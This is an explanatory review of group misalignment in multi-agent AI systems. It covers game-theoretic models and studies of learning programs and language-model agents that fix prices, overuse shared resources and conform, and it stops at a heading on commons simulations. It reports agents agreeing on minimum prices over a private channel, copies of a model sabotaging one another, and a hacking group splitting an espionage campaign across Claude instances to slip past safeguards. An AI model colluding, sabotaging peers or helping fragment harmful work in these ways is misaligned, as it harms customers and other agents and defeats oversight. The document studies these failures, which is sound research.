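# Group misalignment in multi-agent systems: how reasonable agents produce collusion, exploitation and scapegoating

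## What is group misalignment?

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to get computing jobs through a shared queue with limited bandwidth, and had no other means of coordinating. The agents set up programs that polled the queue 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Frequent polling is a sensible way for one agent to get its job through, but when every agent does it, hardly any jobs run.

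Group misalignment is a bad outcome that comes from the way AI agents interact and that no single agent would have brought about alone. An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions. In the experiments of 2025 and 2026, it is nearly always a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with tools, a memory and a role. Several agents that act in a shared environment or exchange messages make up a *multi-agent system*. An agent is *individually aligned* if it behaves acceptably, by a stated standard, when tested alone. Strictly defined, *group misalignment* is a group outcome that violates a standard the members meet when tested alone.

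Whether a group counts as misaligned depends on the standard, and researchers have chosen very different ones. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) count any departure from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models as misalignment. They make no claim about ethics in a wider sense. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) uses a much narrower standard. Populations of 24 agents settle on one of two words, and "misalignment" means that they settle on the word most of them disfavoured before they interacted. The result shows that a group can depart from its members' leanings, but it does not show harm, because the choice of word hurts nobody.

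"Alignment" also has two meanings. In AI safety it means acting on human intentions and values, whereas researchers who train agents together often mean that the agents' objectives agree with one another. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with an earthquake. Agents acting for a charity, two governments and a logistics firm all want to deliver aid, but they could agree on a plan that puts one government's citizens ahead of people in greater need. A price cartel is a plainer case, since its members' objectives agree at their customers' expense.

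*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap formally. It defines a multi-agent system by seven components: the agents, the possible states of the world, the actions, the rule by which actions change the state, what each agent observes, who can message whom, and a utility function for each agent, which scores outcomes by that agent's objective. It then adds a separate objective for the system as a whole. The definition does not require the individual utilities to agree with the system's objective, and group misalignment is possible wherever they differ.

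### Three meanings of "reasonable"

The members of a misaligned group often look reasonable when examined individually. People mean at least three things by this, and the meanings are easy to confuse.

An agent may be reasonable in the sense economists usually give to "rational": it maximises its own payoff, a measure of how well an outcome serves it. Collusion and the overuse of shared resources both rely on this kind of reasonableness. Huang and colleagues simulated markets in which seller agents drifted into keeping prices high, although they had no channel for agreeing to do so. In another of their set-ups, two agents kept moving each other up the queue for cheap computing time while the rest waited. The system as a whole did badly even though each agent did well by its own objective.

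An agent may also be reasonable in the sense that it follows its instructions. This sense applies to failures in the division of labour. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that agents in a team tended to stay within their assigned tasks even when they saw harm that they would have stepped in to prevent if working alone. The researchers are careful not to call this a defect in the agent. Developers train models to keep to their instructions, and an agent that goes beyond them can do damage of its own. Instructions that are each reasonable can also conflict and lead to unreasonable behaviour. When Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, the copies began to sabotage one another.

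The remaining meaning is that the agent behaves well when tested alone. Research on conformity, in which agents adopt a view because others hold it, uses this meaning. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), the experimenters repeatedly picked one agent at random, showed it the opinions of all the others, and asked which of two opinions it supported. Some populations moved towards one opinion when they started evenly split, but ended up backing the other when a large enough majority held it at the start. This happened only with some models and some pairs of opinions. Shen and colleagues also rely on this meaning in their finding that simulated consultancies and software teams broke guidelines that the same model followed when it worked alone.

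Scapegoating means blaming or punishing an agent for a failure out of proportion to its part in it. It can result from payoffs, as when an agent that would lose from a bad review gains by blaming someone else, or from instructions, since an agent told to name the culprit may name one even when there is little evidence.

Huang and colleagues sort twelve of their fifteen risks in a similar way, into failures of incentives, social influence and rigid roles. The other three fit none of these categories. One of them is the drift in meaning as messages pass down a chain of agents.

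The distinction matters because evidence for one kind of reasonableness is not evidence for another. The sellers in Anthropic's pricing experiments aimed at profit, and they colluded almost at once when they had a private channel. This shows that profit-seeking agents can end up colluding, but not whether agents that would refuse a direct request to fix prices also end up fixing them. That second question is more worrying, and an experiment can answer it only if it first tests whether the agents refuse.

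### The single-agent baseline

To attribute a failure to the group, one has to know what a member does without it. The *single-agent baseline* tests this by giving the same model the same task alone. If a group proposes an unlawful scheme and the lone agent does too, the fault lies in the model rather than the group. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same rule to define multi-agent risks, excluding anything that could arise in essentially the same way with one system. At the extreme, some hazards are "entirely absent when agents operate individually" (*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, 2026).

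Shen and colleagues use the same model for the team and the single-agent baseline, so any difference must come from the organisation around the model. But an agent playing "cost analyst" might behave differently because of its role rather than because it is in a team. To control for this, they gave the lone agent the full list of roles in the consulting tasks and asked it to simulate the deliberations before writing its report. In the software tasks they allowed it more iterations, because it had to do the whole job.

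Srinivasan and colleagues use two lone agents instead of one. The first receives the bare task, and the second also gets two sentences telling it that it is responsible for the safety of what it builds. A team should reach the range between their scores, widened to allow for statistical uncertainty. The second agent is included because many proposed remedies for teams add safety language to the prompts, and such a remedy might seem to fix the team when it only reminded the model about safety. The baseline has to be run separately for each task because the gap between team and lone agent can vary widely. A team running on Claude Mythos Preview scored about 59 percentage points below the lone agent on safety when building a sepsis classifier, but only 3 points below when building a news recommender.

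Some tasks need a different baseline. Anthropic divided the facts relevant to a decision, such as whom to hire, among the four agents in each group, so that the facts they all had pointed to the wrong choice. No member could have found the right answer from its own facts, so the baseline was a single agent with all the facts. That agent chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 did so in about 85 per cent of episodes, and groups of the other models in 17 to 36 per cent.

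Collusion is even harder to fit to the strict definition of group misalignment, because an agent cannot collude alone. Researchers usually judge collusion against the price that competing sellers would charge, a standard for markets that does not measure how any seller behaves by itself. Claims about collusion therefore seldom meet the definition unless the experimenters also show that the individual agents reject price-fixing.

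*Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that checking each agent thoroughly is not enough. Standard checks, such as filters for toxic language, look at one agent's output and miss cases in which the best local choices leave the group worse off. The paper adds that a group's plan may depend on which agent speaks first, even when the starting conditions are identical. It is a position paper and offers no measurements of its own, but if speaking order matters, facts about the individual agents are not enough to determine what the group will do.

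### Attacks and bad members

A group of agents can do harm without being misaligned in this sense. Anderson's 2026 essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes how the hacking group GTG-1002 used Claude to break a cyber-espionage campaign into harmless-looking pieces and handed the pieces to other copies of Claude. The agents acted together, but the plan came from the hackers. This is an attack, and the remedy is to catch the attacker or detect the pattern of requests.

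Attacks of this sort work because agents can do things together that none of them can do alone, which is true even when there is no attacker. Suppose that reaching some forbidden goal takes two abilities, and that one agent has the first and another agent has the second. The pair can reach the goal even though neither agent can reach it alone. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves this formally, with an example that uses just three capabilities. Checking components one at a time therefore gives no guarantee about the assembled system. The theorem covers what agents are able to do, but it doesn't establish how often agents that mean no harm will combine their abilities in a harmful way. That question needs experiments, and Shen and colleagues and Srinivasan and colleagues both designed theirs so that the agents share a goal and none has an adversarial role.

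Group misalignment also differs from the case of a single bad member. If one agent in a team has a corrupted prompt or hostile aims, it should fail the standard when tested alone, and the team's failure is then a failure to contain it. Real incidents can be hard to classify. Anderson notes that some agents that encouraged each other in a cyberattack had probably begun to misbehave before they made contact, so one could object that nobody had shown the individual agents to be aligned.

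### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify multi-agent failures by whether the people in charge want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents share the same goals.

*Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated it with two driving models, training one on the American convention of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle and the other on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. Either convention works if everyone follows it, but the trained pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained versions of the models.

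*Conflict* is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ. The term is broader here than in ordinary speech and does not require hostility. It covers any outcome that could be improved for at least one agent without making another worse off, provided that the agents' interests partly overlap and partly diverge. For example, an AI assistant might reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later, which is convenient for the user but a nuisance if every assistant does it.

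*Collusion* is unwanted cooperation, typically secret and harmful to someone else. It is *explicit* if the parties communicate an agreement and *tacit* if they do not. Hammond and colleagues extend the term to jointly misaligned agents that are not rivals. Under that definition, a team of consulting agents that produces a predatory lending plan is also colluding, although most people would not call it that.

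The scheme sorts failures by what agents want, so it suits collusion and the overuse of resources better than conformity, where agents may want nothing in particular and still talk each other into an error. Misplaced blame partly fits under miscoordination, because when many agents act at once, it can be unclear whose action caused the result, a problem the authors call credit assignment. They also expect miscoordination to decrease as models get better at communicating, while conflict and collusion may get worse as models become more capable, because those failures come from the agents' objectives rather than a lack of competence.

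Seven risk factors can lead to these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that only the collective has), and weaknesses in multi-agent security. The Cooperative AI Foundation announced this taxonomy in *New Report* (2025) and wrote that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. Eighteen months later, Anderson counted three prominent incidents in which several agents had acted together.

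### A public goods game

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. One small game contains most of the ideas that the study of group misalignment borrows from game theory.

Four agents hold 10 tokens each. Each decides, without knowing the others' decisions, how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and shares it equally among all four, including those who put in nothing. If agent *i* contributes *c* tokens and the four together contribute *C*, its payoff is

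10 − *c* + (1.6 ÷ 4) × *C* = 10 − *c* + 0.4*C*.

If all agents contribute everything, the pot of 40 becomes 64 and each agent ends with 16. If none contributes, each keeps its 10. If one agent keeps its tokens while the others contribute all of theirs, the pot of 30 becomes 48 and every agent receives 12. The agent that kept its tokens then has 22, while the others have 12. *Free riding* means benefiting from others' contributions without making any. *Defection* is the broader term for taking the action that benefits oneself at the expense of the cooperation the group expects.

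The free rider's gain over contributing is 22 − 16 = 6, and it stays at 6 whatever the others do:

| Others who contribute 10 | Payoff from contributing 10 | Payoff from keeping 10 | Gain from keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| 3 | 16 | 22 | 6 |

Under the formula, a token that an agent keeps is worth 1 to it, while a token that it contributes returns only 0.4, because the other three agents receive the rest of the 1.6. The agent therefore loses 0.6 on each token it contributes, or 6 on ten tokens. The others' contributions raise both payoff columns by the same amount, so they don't change this loss. *Coopshift* (2026) gives the same result for groups of three and five, where an agent's loss on each unit it contributes is one minus its return on that unit, however many others contribute.

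A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. If everyone contributes, any agent can raise its payoff from 16 to 22 by stopping, so full contribution is not an equilibrium. The only equilibrium is zero contribution, where an agent that started to contribute alone would drop from 10 to 4. This leaves every agent with 10 when each could have had 16. The game is a *social dilemma*, a situation in which each agent gains by defecting but all are worse off if all defect.

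The dilemma exists only when the multiplier is between 1 and 4, the size of the group. Below 1, contributing would waste tokens, and above 4, each token would return more than 1 to its owner, so even selfish agents would contribute. Within that range, the temptation to free ride depends on the multiplier divided by the size of the group, which economists call the marginal per capita return. Adding members without raising the multiplier lowers this return and makes free riding more tempting. The return is 0.4 here, as in the main simulations of *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026). *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) also uses a multiplier of 1.6 but has only two players, so the return is 0.8 and a player who keeps all ten tokens gains only 2.

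All this assumes that agents maximise tokens. A language model may not, so knowing how the payoffs tempt it is not enough to predict what it will do. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, asking agents what they expected of the others clearly affected their behaviour at returns of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, with no evidence that the size of the effect depended on the return.

The incentives change when the same agents play repeatedly and can see what happened before, which makes it a *repeated game*. Suppose that each agent contributes as long as everyone has done so, and stops for good once anyone defects. A defector now collects 22 instead of 16 in the current round, but 10 instead of 16 in every later round, so it gains 6 once and loses 6 in each round that follows. If there is always a probability *p* of another round, the expected number of later rounds is *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), which equals 1 when *p* is one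 half. When *p* is at least one half, there is therefore no expected gain from defecting, and full contribution can be an equilibrium too. This no longer works if the agents know which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to contribute in that round, so nobody can expect a reward for contributing in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Cooperation is also harder to sustain in larger groups. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) points out that two players can each sustain cooperation by reciprocating a specific partner's actions, while a four-player public good needs the whole group to keep cooperating. If an agent withholds its 10 tokens to punish a free rider, each of the other three loses 4 tokens, including the two who did nothing wrong. Those two may reasonably see this as a second defection. *Understanding LLM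 Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) uses groups of three because that is the smallest size at which some members can side together against another.

The payoffs in the game also leave out everyone who is not playing. Sellers in a market face the same kind of dilemma, since they all earn more if they all keep prices high, but each gains by undercutting the rest. Customers benefit when a seller defects. The expectation of dealing with each other for a long time and the threat of retaliation, which can sustain a public good, can also sustain a cartel.

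## How do agents come to collude?

Most experiments on collusion between AI agents use the *Bertrand game*, a model of price competition. Several sellers offer the same product, pay the same cost to supply it and set their prices at the same time. Every customer buys from the cheapest seller, and sellers that tie for cheapest split the sales.

Three sellers each have a cost of 10 and compete for one sale per round. If all three charge 16, each earns 2, a third of the margin of 6. A seller that drops its price to 15 wins the sale and earns 5. The other two now earn nothing, so each would gain by charging 14, and the same reasoning applies at 14 and at 13.

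Sellers stop undercutting each other around cost. When everyone charges 10, a seller that raises its price sells nothing, and one that lowers it makes a loss. Everyone charging 10 is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even with only two sellers. If prices move in whole units, a common price of 11 is also an equilibrium, because each seller earns a third of a unit and would earn nothing by undercutting to 10. Experiments that restrict sellers to discrete prices therefore treat the lowest few as competitive.

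Real products usually differ, so some customers stay with a seller that charges a little more. The equilibrium price is then above cost but below the *monopoly price*, which a single owner of all the firms would choose. Several of the experiments below use the same market, in which cost is 1, the equilibrium price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92.

### When high prices survive repetition

Repetition can keep prices high in the same way it can sustain a public good. Suppose *n* sellers all charge the monopoly price and split the monopoly profit *M*, so each earns *M*/*n* per round. If any seller undercuts the others, all of them charge cost in every later round.

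How much the threat matters depends on how much a seller values the future. The *discount factor* *d*, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. It can stand for impatience or for the chance that there will be a next round. A seller that keeps to the monopoly price earns a stream of profits worth

*M*/*n* × (1 + *d* + *d*² + …) = *M* ÷ (*n*(1 − *d*)).

A seller that undercuts very slightly takes almost the whole of *M* once and earns nothing afterwards. Colluding therefore pays if

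*M* ÷ (*n*(1 − *d*)) ≥ *M*, which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

The minimum *d* rises from 0.67 with three sellers to 0.875 with eight, because each colluding seller gets a smaller share and has more to gain by taking the whole market. If *d* is the chance of another round, these minimums mean an average of two and seven further rounds, respectively.

The threat is credible because a seller whose rivals price at cost can't do better than pricing at cost too. The price war doesn't have to last forever. With three sellers, a seller who undercuts gains 2*M*/3 once and loses *M*/3 in each round of the war, so three rounds are enough to deter it if *d* is at least about 0.81.

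*M* cancels out of the condition, so the same threshold applies to any common price between cost and the monopoly price. Economists call the general result the folk theorem. In the version that *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) uses, tacit collusion is sustainable if and only if the players are patient enough. But the theorem doesn't predict which of the many sustainable prices a group of sellers will reach, or whether they will leave the competitive price at all, so researchers need experiments to find out.

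### Collusion by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would find collusive strategies without any instruction to do so. They used *Q-learning*, a method in which a program keeps a table of estimates. Each entry estimates the long-run profit from charging a certain price in a certain situation. After each round, the program updates the entry for the price it has just charged:

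new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + *d* × best estimate in the new situation).

The learning rate α sets how far one result moves the estimate. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but it sometimes explores by picking a price at random, and does so less often over time.

In the main experiment, two such programs sold slightly different products and could each choose from 15 prices. The "situation" was the pair of prices from the previous round, so each table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The discount factor was 0.95. The programs could not communicate and started with no knowledge of the market. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and counted a session as finished when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds.

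They measured the result by the *profit gain*:

(average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The measure of collusion is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. It was between 0.70 and 0.90 across a wide range of learning and exploration rates.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, since a program may charge too much because it has learned badly. Earlier researchers had found high prices even among programs with no memory of past rounds, which cannot punish a rival for an earlier price cut. Calvano and colleagues therefore looked for punishment. Once the programs had settled, they forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both then returned to the old level, usually within five to seven rounds. The second program dropped, for example, from a shared price of 1.78 to about 1.54. In more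 than 95 per cent of cases, the forced cut was unprofitable for the program that made it.

As theory predicts, the programs priced almost competitively when *d* was reduced to 0.35, too low for collusion to be profitable in this market. The profit gain fell to 0.16, and about 0.12 of that could come from the spacing of the price grid alone. Programs without memory also made only modest gains. Together with the forced price cuts, these results are good evidence that the high prices came from reward and punishment.

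Adding sellers made collusion harder, as the derivation predicts, but did not eliminate it. The profit gain fell from 0.85 with two sellers to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Early laboratory experiments with people almost never found tacit collusion among four or more sellers, although some later ones did. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) compared people and learning programs in the same market. With three firms, programs weakened competition when most firms used them and the human sellers were inexperienced.

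Whether agents that learn from profits come to collude depends heavily on the learning algorithm, so a result for one algorithm is weak evidence about another. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven other standard learning algorithms in a market with identical products. After ten million rounds, most pairs had settled on prices near cost. The clearest exception was UCB, an algorithm that favours options it has tried less often. Two copies of it kept prices close to the maximum. Q-learning programs also kept a profit gain above 0.77 with identical products in Calvano and colleagues' tests.

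### Sellers that run on language models

A language model is already trained when its owner gives it a goal in words. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, placed two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market Calvano and colleagues used. Each run lasted 300 rounds. Before setting a price, an agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past rounds, as well as its notes to itself from the previous round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not mention collusion, retaliation or the fact that its rival was a computer program. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

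The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. The first repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. The second mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level under both versions, but they were considerably higher under the first, and profits came close to the monopoly level. Agents with the first version also said that undercutting sells more, in 20 out of 20 tries, so the second version gave them no new information. The wording seems to have changed what the agents focused on.

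In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions. The average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, which is a profit gain of about 0.43. GPT-5.2 still kept prices above the competitive level, but by less than GPT-4 had.

Punishment is harder to show here than with Q-learning, because a language model has no table of strategies to inspect. Fish and colleagues looked for it in the agents' prices and notes. For each 1.00 that a rival's last price was lower, an agent's price was about 0.10 lower under the first version of the instructions and 0.02 lower under the second. The pattern fits punishment and reward, but the response is mild, and an agent that drifted towards its rival's price would produce it too.

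The agents' written plans give more direct evidence. Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to an early round, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set its price again. Prices rose by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup, and sentences about undercutting lowered them by a similar amount. So the plans influence the price, and fear of a price war is one reason it stays high, though probably a small one, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the plans mentioned a price war.

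In theory, a less patient seller should find collusion less attractive. Fish and colleagues told some agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, but the average price barely fell, from 1.689 to 1.685. The derivation explains why patient sellers can sustain a high price, but these agents may not have chosen it by weighing present profit against future profit.

When the researchers asked GPT-4, through ChatGPT, whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said it would not and called price-fixing illegal and unethical. With this answer, the case comes close to meeting the strict definition of group misalignment, but it is only one exchange with a chatbot, and the researchers did not test the pricing agents themselves this way. The exchange does show that a merchant cannot rule out collusion by asking the model.

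### What agents can say and see

Agents that can message each other can collude by agreeing on prices. Anthropic put between three and eight profit-seeking agents in a Bertrand game. When the agents had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Agents in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest between vending-machine businesses, also formed cartels.

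An agent that has agreed to a minimum price still gains by undercutting it unless it expects the others to retaliate, so a promise alone does not sustain collusion. Messages help agents choose one price out of the many that patient sellers could sustain.

Anthropic also removed every direct channel between the agents, and they then matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion, but matching prices alone don't establish it, because identical sellers that compete also end up at the same price, which is their cost. The evidence for collusion would be how far the shared price stayed above the cost of 10, and Anthropic does not give that figure. Anthropic's explanation is that copies of one model tend to make the same choices, which removes the differences that normally drive competition. Similarity can also hurt the agents. In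 a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents all defected at the same time and lost much of their reward.

Huang and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with three sellers, a cost of 10 and ten rounds. They describe its result as tacit collusion, but each seller could broadcast a short message to the others in every round. The collusion was tacit only in the sense that no instruction mentioned joint pricing. They ran each of three sets of instructions five times:

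| Instructions | Runs with collusion |
|---|---|
| Description of the market and the goal of maximising total profit | 1 of 5 |
| The same, plus advice to value long-term returns | 0 of 5 |
| The same advice, plus a patient, reward-seeking persona | 3 of 5 |

The researchers suggest that the persona made collusion more likely, but the numbers are too small to support this. If the persona had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 0 and 3 would still occur about one time in six. Their test for collusion was also loose. They counted a run as collusive if prices drifted upwards over the ten rounds or if the winning price stayed at 15 or more. Their formal definition also requires that the sellers' responses deter undercutting, which they did not test. The experiment shows that such agents sometimes raise prices together but often do not.

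Whether prices rise depends partly on what an agent can observe. Bichler and colleagues compared two setups for language-model sellers of identical products. In the first, the agent read a full record that included its rival's prices, then set a price every round. In the second, it read a summary of its own results and, every 25 or 50 rounds, gave a set of probabilities from which a computer drew its prices. Pairs of agents kept prices high in the first setup, but in the second their prices fell quickly to near cost.

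To find out which difference mattered, the researchers changed one feature at a time in a market where the sellers' products differed. Prices stayed high when the agent gave probabilities instead of a single price. Hiding the rival's prices and replacing the full record with a summary lowered them the most. Each condition had five runs, and results varied widely between runs, so the size of these effects is uncertain. Their direction makes sense, since a seller that cannot see a rival's price has trouble telling a price cut from a week of weak demand, and so cannot reliably punish the cut. Nearly all of the agents' notes discussed the rival when the agent saw the rival's prices and the full record, and very few did when it saw neither.

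### Collusion through a shared mistake

Trading programs can collude by trading cautiously. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated a financial market in which several learning programs had private information about an asset. Each could profit by trading on it, but heavy trading moves the price and reveals the information. If all the programs trade cautiously, they keep their advantage for longer and earn more than they would by competing. The simulated programs learned to do this in two ways.

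One way trading programs can collude is by punishing excessive trading. The programs trade cautiously until the price swings by more than a certain amount, which acts as a sign that somebody has traded too much. Then they all trade aggressively, which is the equivalent of a price war. This works when the market has little random noise, because in a noisy market a swing is only weak evidence of what anyone did.

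In noisy markets, the programs avoided aggressive trades because of a flaw in how they learn. When an aggressive trade lost money through bad luck, a program rated the strategy so low that it never tried it again. All the programs had this bias, so they all became cautious without needing threats. Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, the researchers' own account, calls this collusion through "artificial stupidity". Dou told *Fortune* that the strategy looks mistaken for each program, yet all of them profit because none takes advantage of the others (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Artificial stupidity' made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised*).

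The second mechanism is not collusion by Calvano and colleagues' standard, because nothing punishes a program that deviates. They thought such errors would matter little in practice, since firms would soon drop software that grossly failed to optimise. The trading result weakens that argument, because an owner has no obvious reason to replace a program that makes money. But a competitor with a better learning method could trade aggressively without provoking retaliation, so this restraint is probably more fragile than restraint enforced by punishment.

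The columnist Aaron Brown argues in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025) that "collusion" is the wrong word, because it means a secret agreement and the Wharton paper's own abstract rules out any agreement, communication or intent. He is right about ordinary usage, but the harm to everyone else does not depend on the word. In slides for a central-banking forum, Goldstein (2026) lists as harms lower liquidity, which makes it harder to trade without moving the price, and less informative prices. The slides also describe newer simulations in which programs that plan ahead create bubbles by buying together and then selling together.

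### Are the algorithms too slow or too easy to exploit?

Critics have doubted that any of this could happen in a real market. In a typical setting of Calvano and colleagues' experiment, Q-learning programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take eight years if prices changed every five minutes. A rival could also take advantage of a program while it was still learning.

Calvano and colleagues partly answer this. Profits began to rise long before the programs had settled, and firms could train their software in simulation first. Such training transfers poorly, because each pair of programs learns its own way of coordinating. When the researchers matched trained programs with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20. The gain then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time.

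Language models largely remove the problem of speed. Fish and colleagues' agents reached high prices within 300 rounds with no special training. In a single run by Bichler and colleagues, a language-model agent competed against a simple pricing rule that could not plan or agree to anything. The rule raised its price one step after a sale and lowered it one step after a round without one. From round 3 onwards, the agent matched the rule's price exactly. Each tie counted as a sale, so the rule kept raising its price, and both sellers reached the maximum in round 21.

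The objection about exploitation is more convincing. When Fish and colleagues paired agents with different instructions, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the agent whose instructions mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more. Bichler and colleagues found a stronger case when a language-model agent competed with a seller using coin betting, a learning method that uses the rival's observed prices. The coin-betting seller priced one or two steps below the agent and took 71 per cent of their combined profit over 300 rounds. After about 200 rounds the agent abandoned its high price, and both prices fell most of the way to cost. A single competitor that watches prices and keeps undercutting can therefore break up this kind of arrangement.

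Bichler and colleagues' language-model agents took 71 to 72 per cent of combined profit over 2,000 rounds against four slower algorithms, mostly by undercutting them. This gives firms a reason to switch to language models, and the switch may lower prices at first. Once most sellers have switched, the models compete with one another, and the price depends on how their owners have set them up.

### Evidence from real markets

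Field evidence is scarce because firms seldom disclose what software they use or how it works. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, some of which had adopted pricing software. Their main comparison was of local markets with two stations, where margins rose after both had adopted the software but not when only one had, according to the summary in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026).

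We would expect this pattern from collusion. If the software only helped a station judge demand, a lone adopter should have benefited too. But we can't tell from the comparison what strategy the software followed, and the programs were an earlier generation, not language models. Prices can also rise without coordination. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites Brown and MacKay (2023), who show that when some sellers can change their prices faster than others, prices rise for all of them.

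Firms now use language models to help set prices. Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among those that have adopted generative AI for pricing. But the evidence that language models collude still comes from simulations.

### Why competition law fits tacit collusion badly

Competition law mainly prohibits agreements. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and "concerted practices" between firms. Neither prohibits a seller from watching its rivals' prices and setting its own accordingly, even if everyone's prices end up high.

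The condition for stable collusion, *d* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*, depends on how patient the sellers are and how many there are, but not on whether they communicate. According to Calvano and colleagues, the law is lenient toward tacit collusion partly because people were believed to rarely manage to collude without talking, and partly because a remedy is hard to find. A court can order competitors to stop meeting, but it can hardly order them to ignore each other's prices.

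Software makes an agreement harder to find. Calvano and colleagues write that Q-learning programs "leave no trace whatever of concerted action". Goldstein told *Fortune* that regulators have looked for communication between traders, but there is none in his simulations. Intent is just as hard to establish. Several merchants, acting in good faith and unaware of one another, could each tell a language model to maximise profit and still end up charging customers a collusive price.

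Software is easier to test than people. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could subpoena a pricing algorithm and run it in a replica of the market to see, for example, how it responds to a price cut. A test of a language model would have to reproduce the whole set-up, including what the agent can see, because Bichler and colleagues' results show that the same model may compete in one arrangement and keep prices high in another.

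In August 2026, Fish and colleagues still described rules for such agents as future regulation. Enforcers have begun to pressure the firms that use these agents. Daniel Glad, a senior official for criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, said in a 2026 speech that a company has no serious compliance programme if nobody there understands its pricing technology. "'The model did it' is not compliance," he added. The speech concerns how companies supervise their software and does not make tacit collusion an offence.

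Explicit collusion between agents would be easier to prosecute than tacit collusion. When Anthropic's agents negotiated minimum prices, they left a written record of an agreement, while the agents that matched prices through a public listings board left none. Even with such a record, a court would still have to decide whether a deal between two programs binds the firms that run them.

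## When do agents overuse shared resources or sabotage each other?

Agents can harm outsiders by cooperating, as members of a cartel do, but they can also harm one another by failing to cooperate. The oldest model of this failure is the *commons*, a resource such as a fishery or pasture that many users share and that shrinks if together they take too much.

### How a commons collapses

Suppose five agents fish a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month they take their catch, and then the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the lake holds *S* tons and the agents catch *H* tons in total, next month's stock is 2(*S* − *H*) or 100, whichever is smaller.

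The stock doesn't shrink as long as 2(*S* − *H*) is at least *S*, which means that the agents can safely catch up to half of it. From a full lake they can take 50 tons every month, or 10 tons each. If each takes 12 tons instead, the lake is empty in the third month:

| Month | Stock at start | Total catch | Fish left | Stock after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
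| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

By then each agent has caught 32 tons. Ten tons a month would have given it 120 over a year.

An agent still has a reason to take more than its share. If four agents take 10 tons and the fifth takes 11, the lake starts the next month with 98 tons, and the group has to catch 2 tons less than usual to refill it. If all five share that cut equally, each loses 0.4 tons. The agent that took the extra ton is still 0.6 tons ahead, while the group has lost a ton. As in the public goods game, the agent keeps the whole gain and bears only part of the loss.

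Unlike in the public goods game, the damage carries over from one round to the next. An agent that overfishes the lake reduces its own later catches, so a patient agent has a selfish reason to hold back. The strength of that reason depends on how much the agent values the future and how many fish it expects the others to leave.

### GovSim and later models

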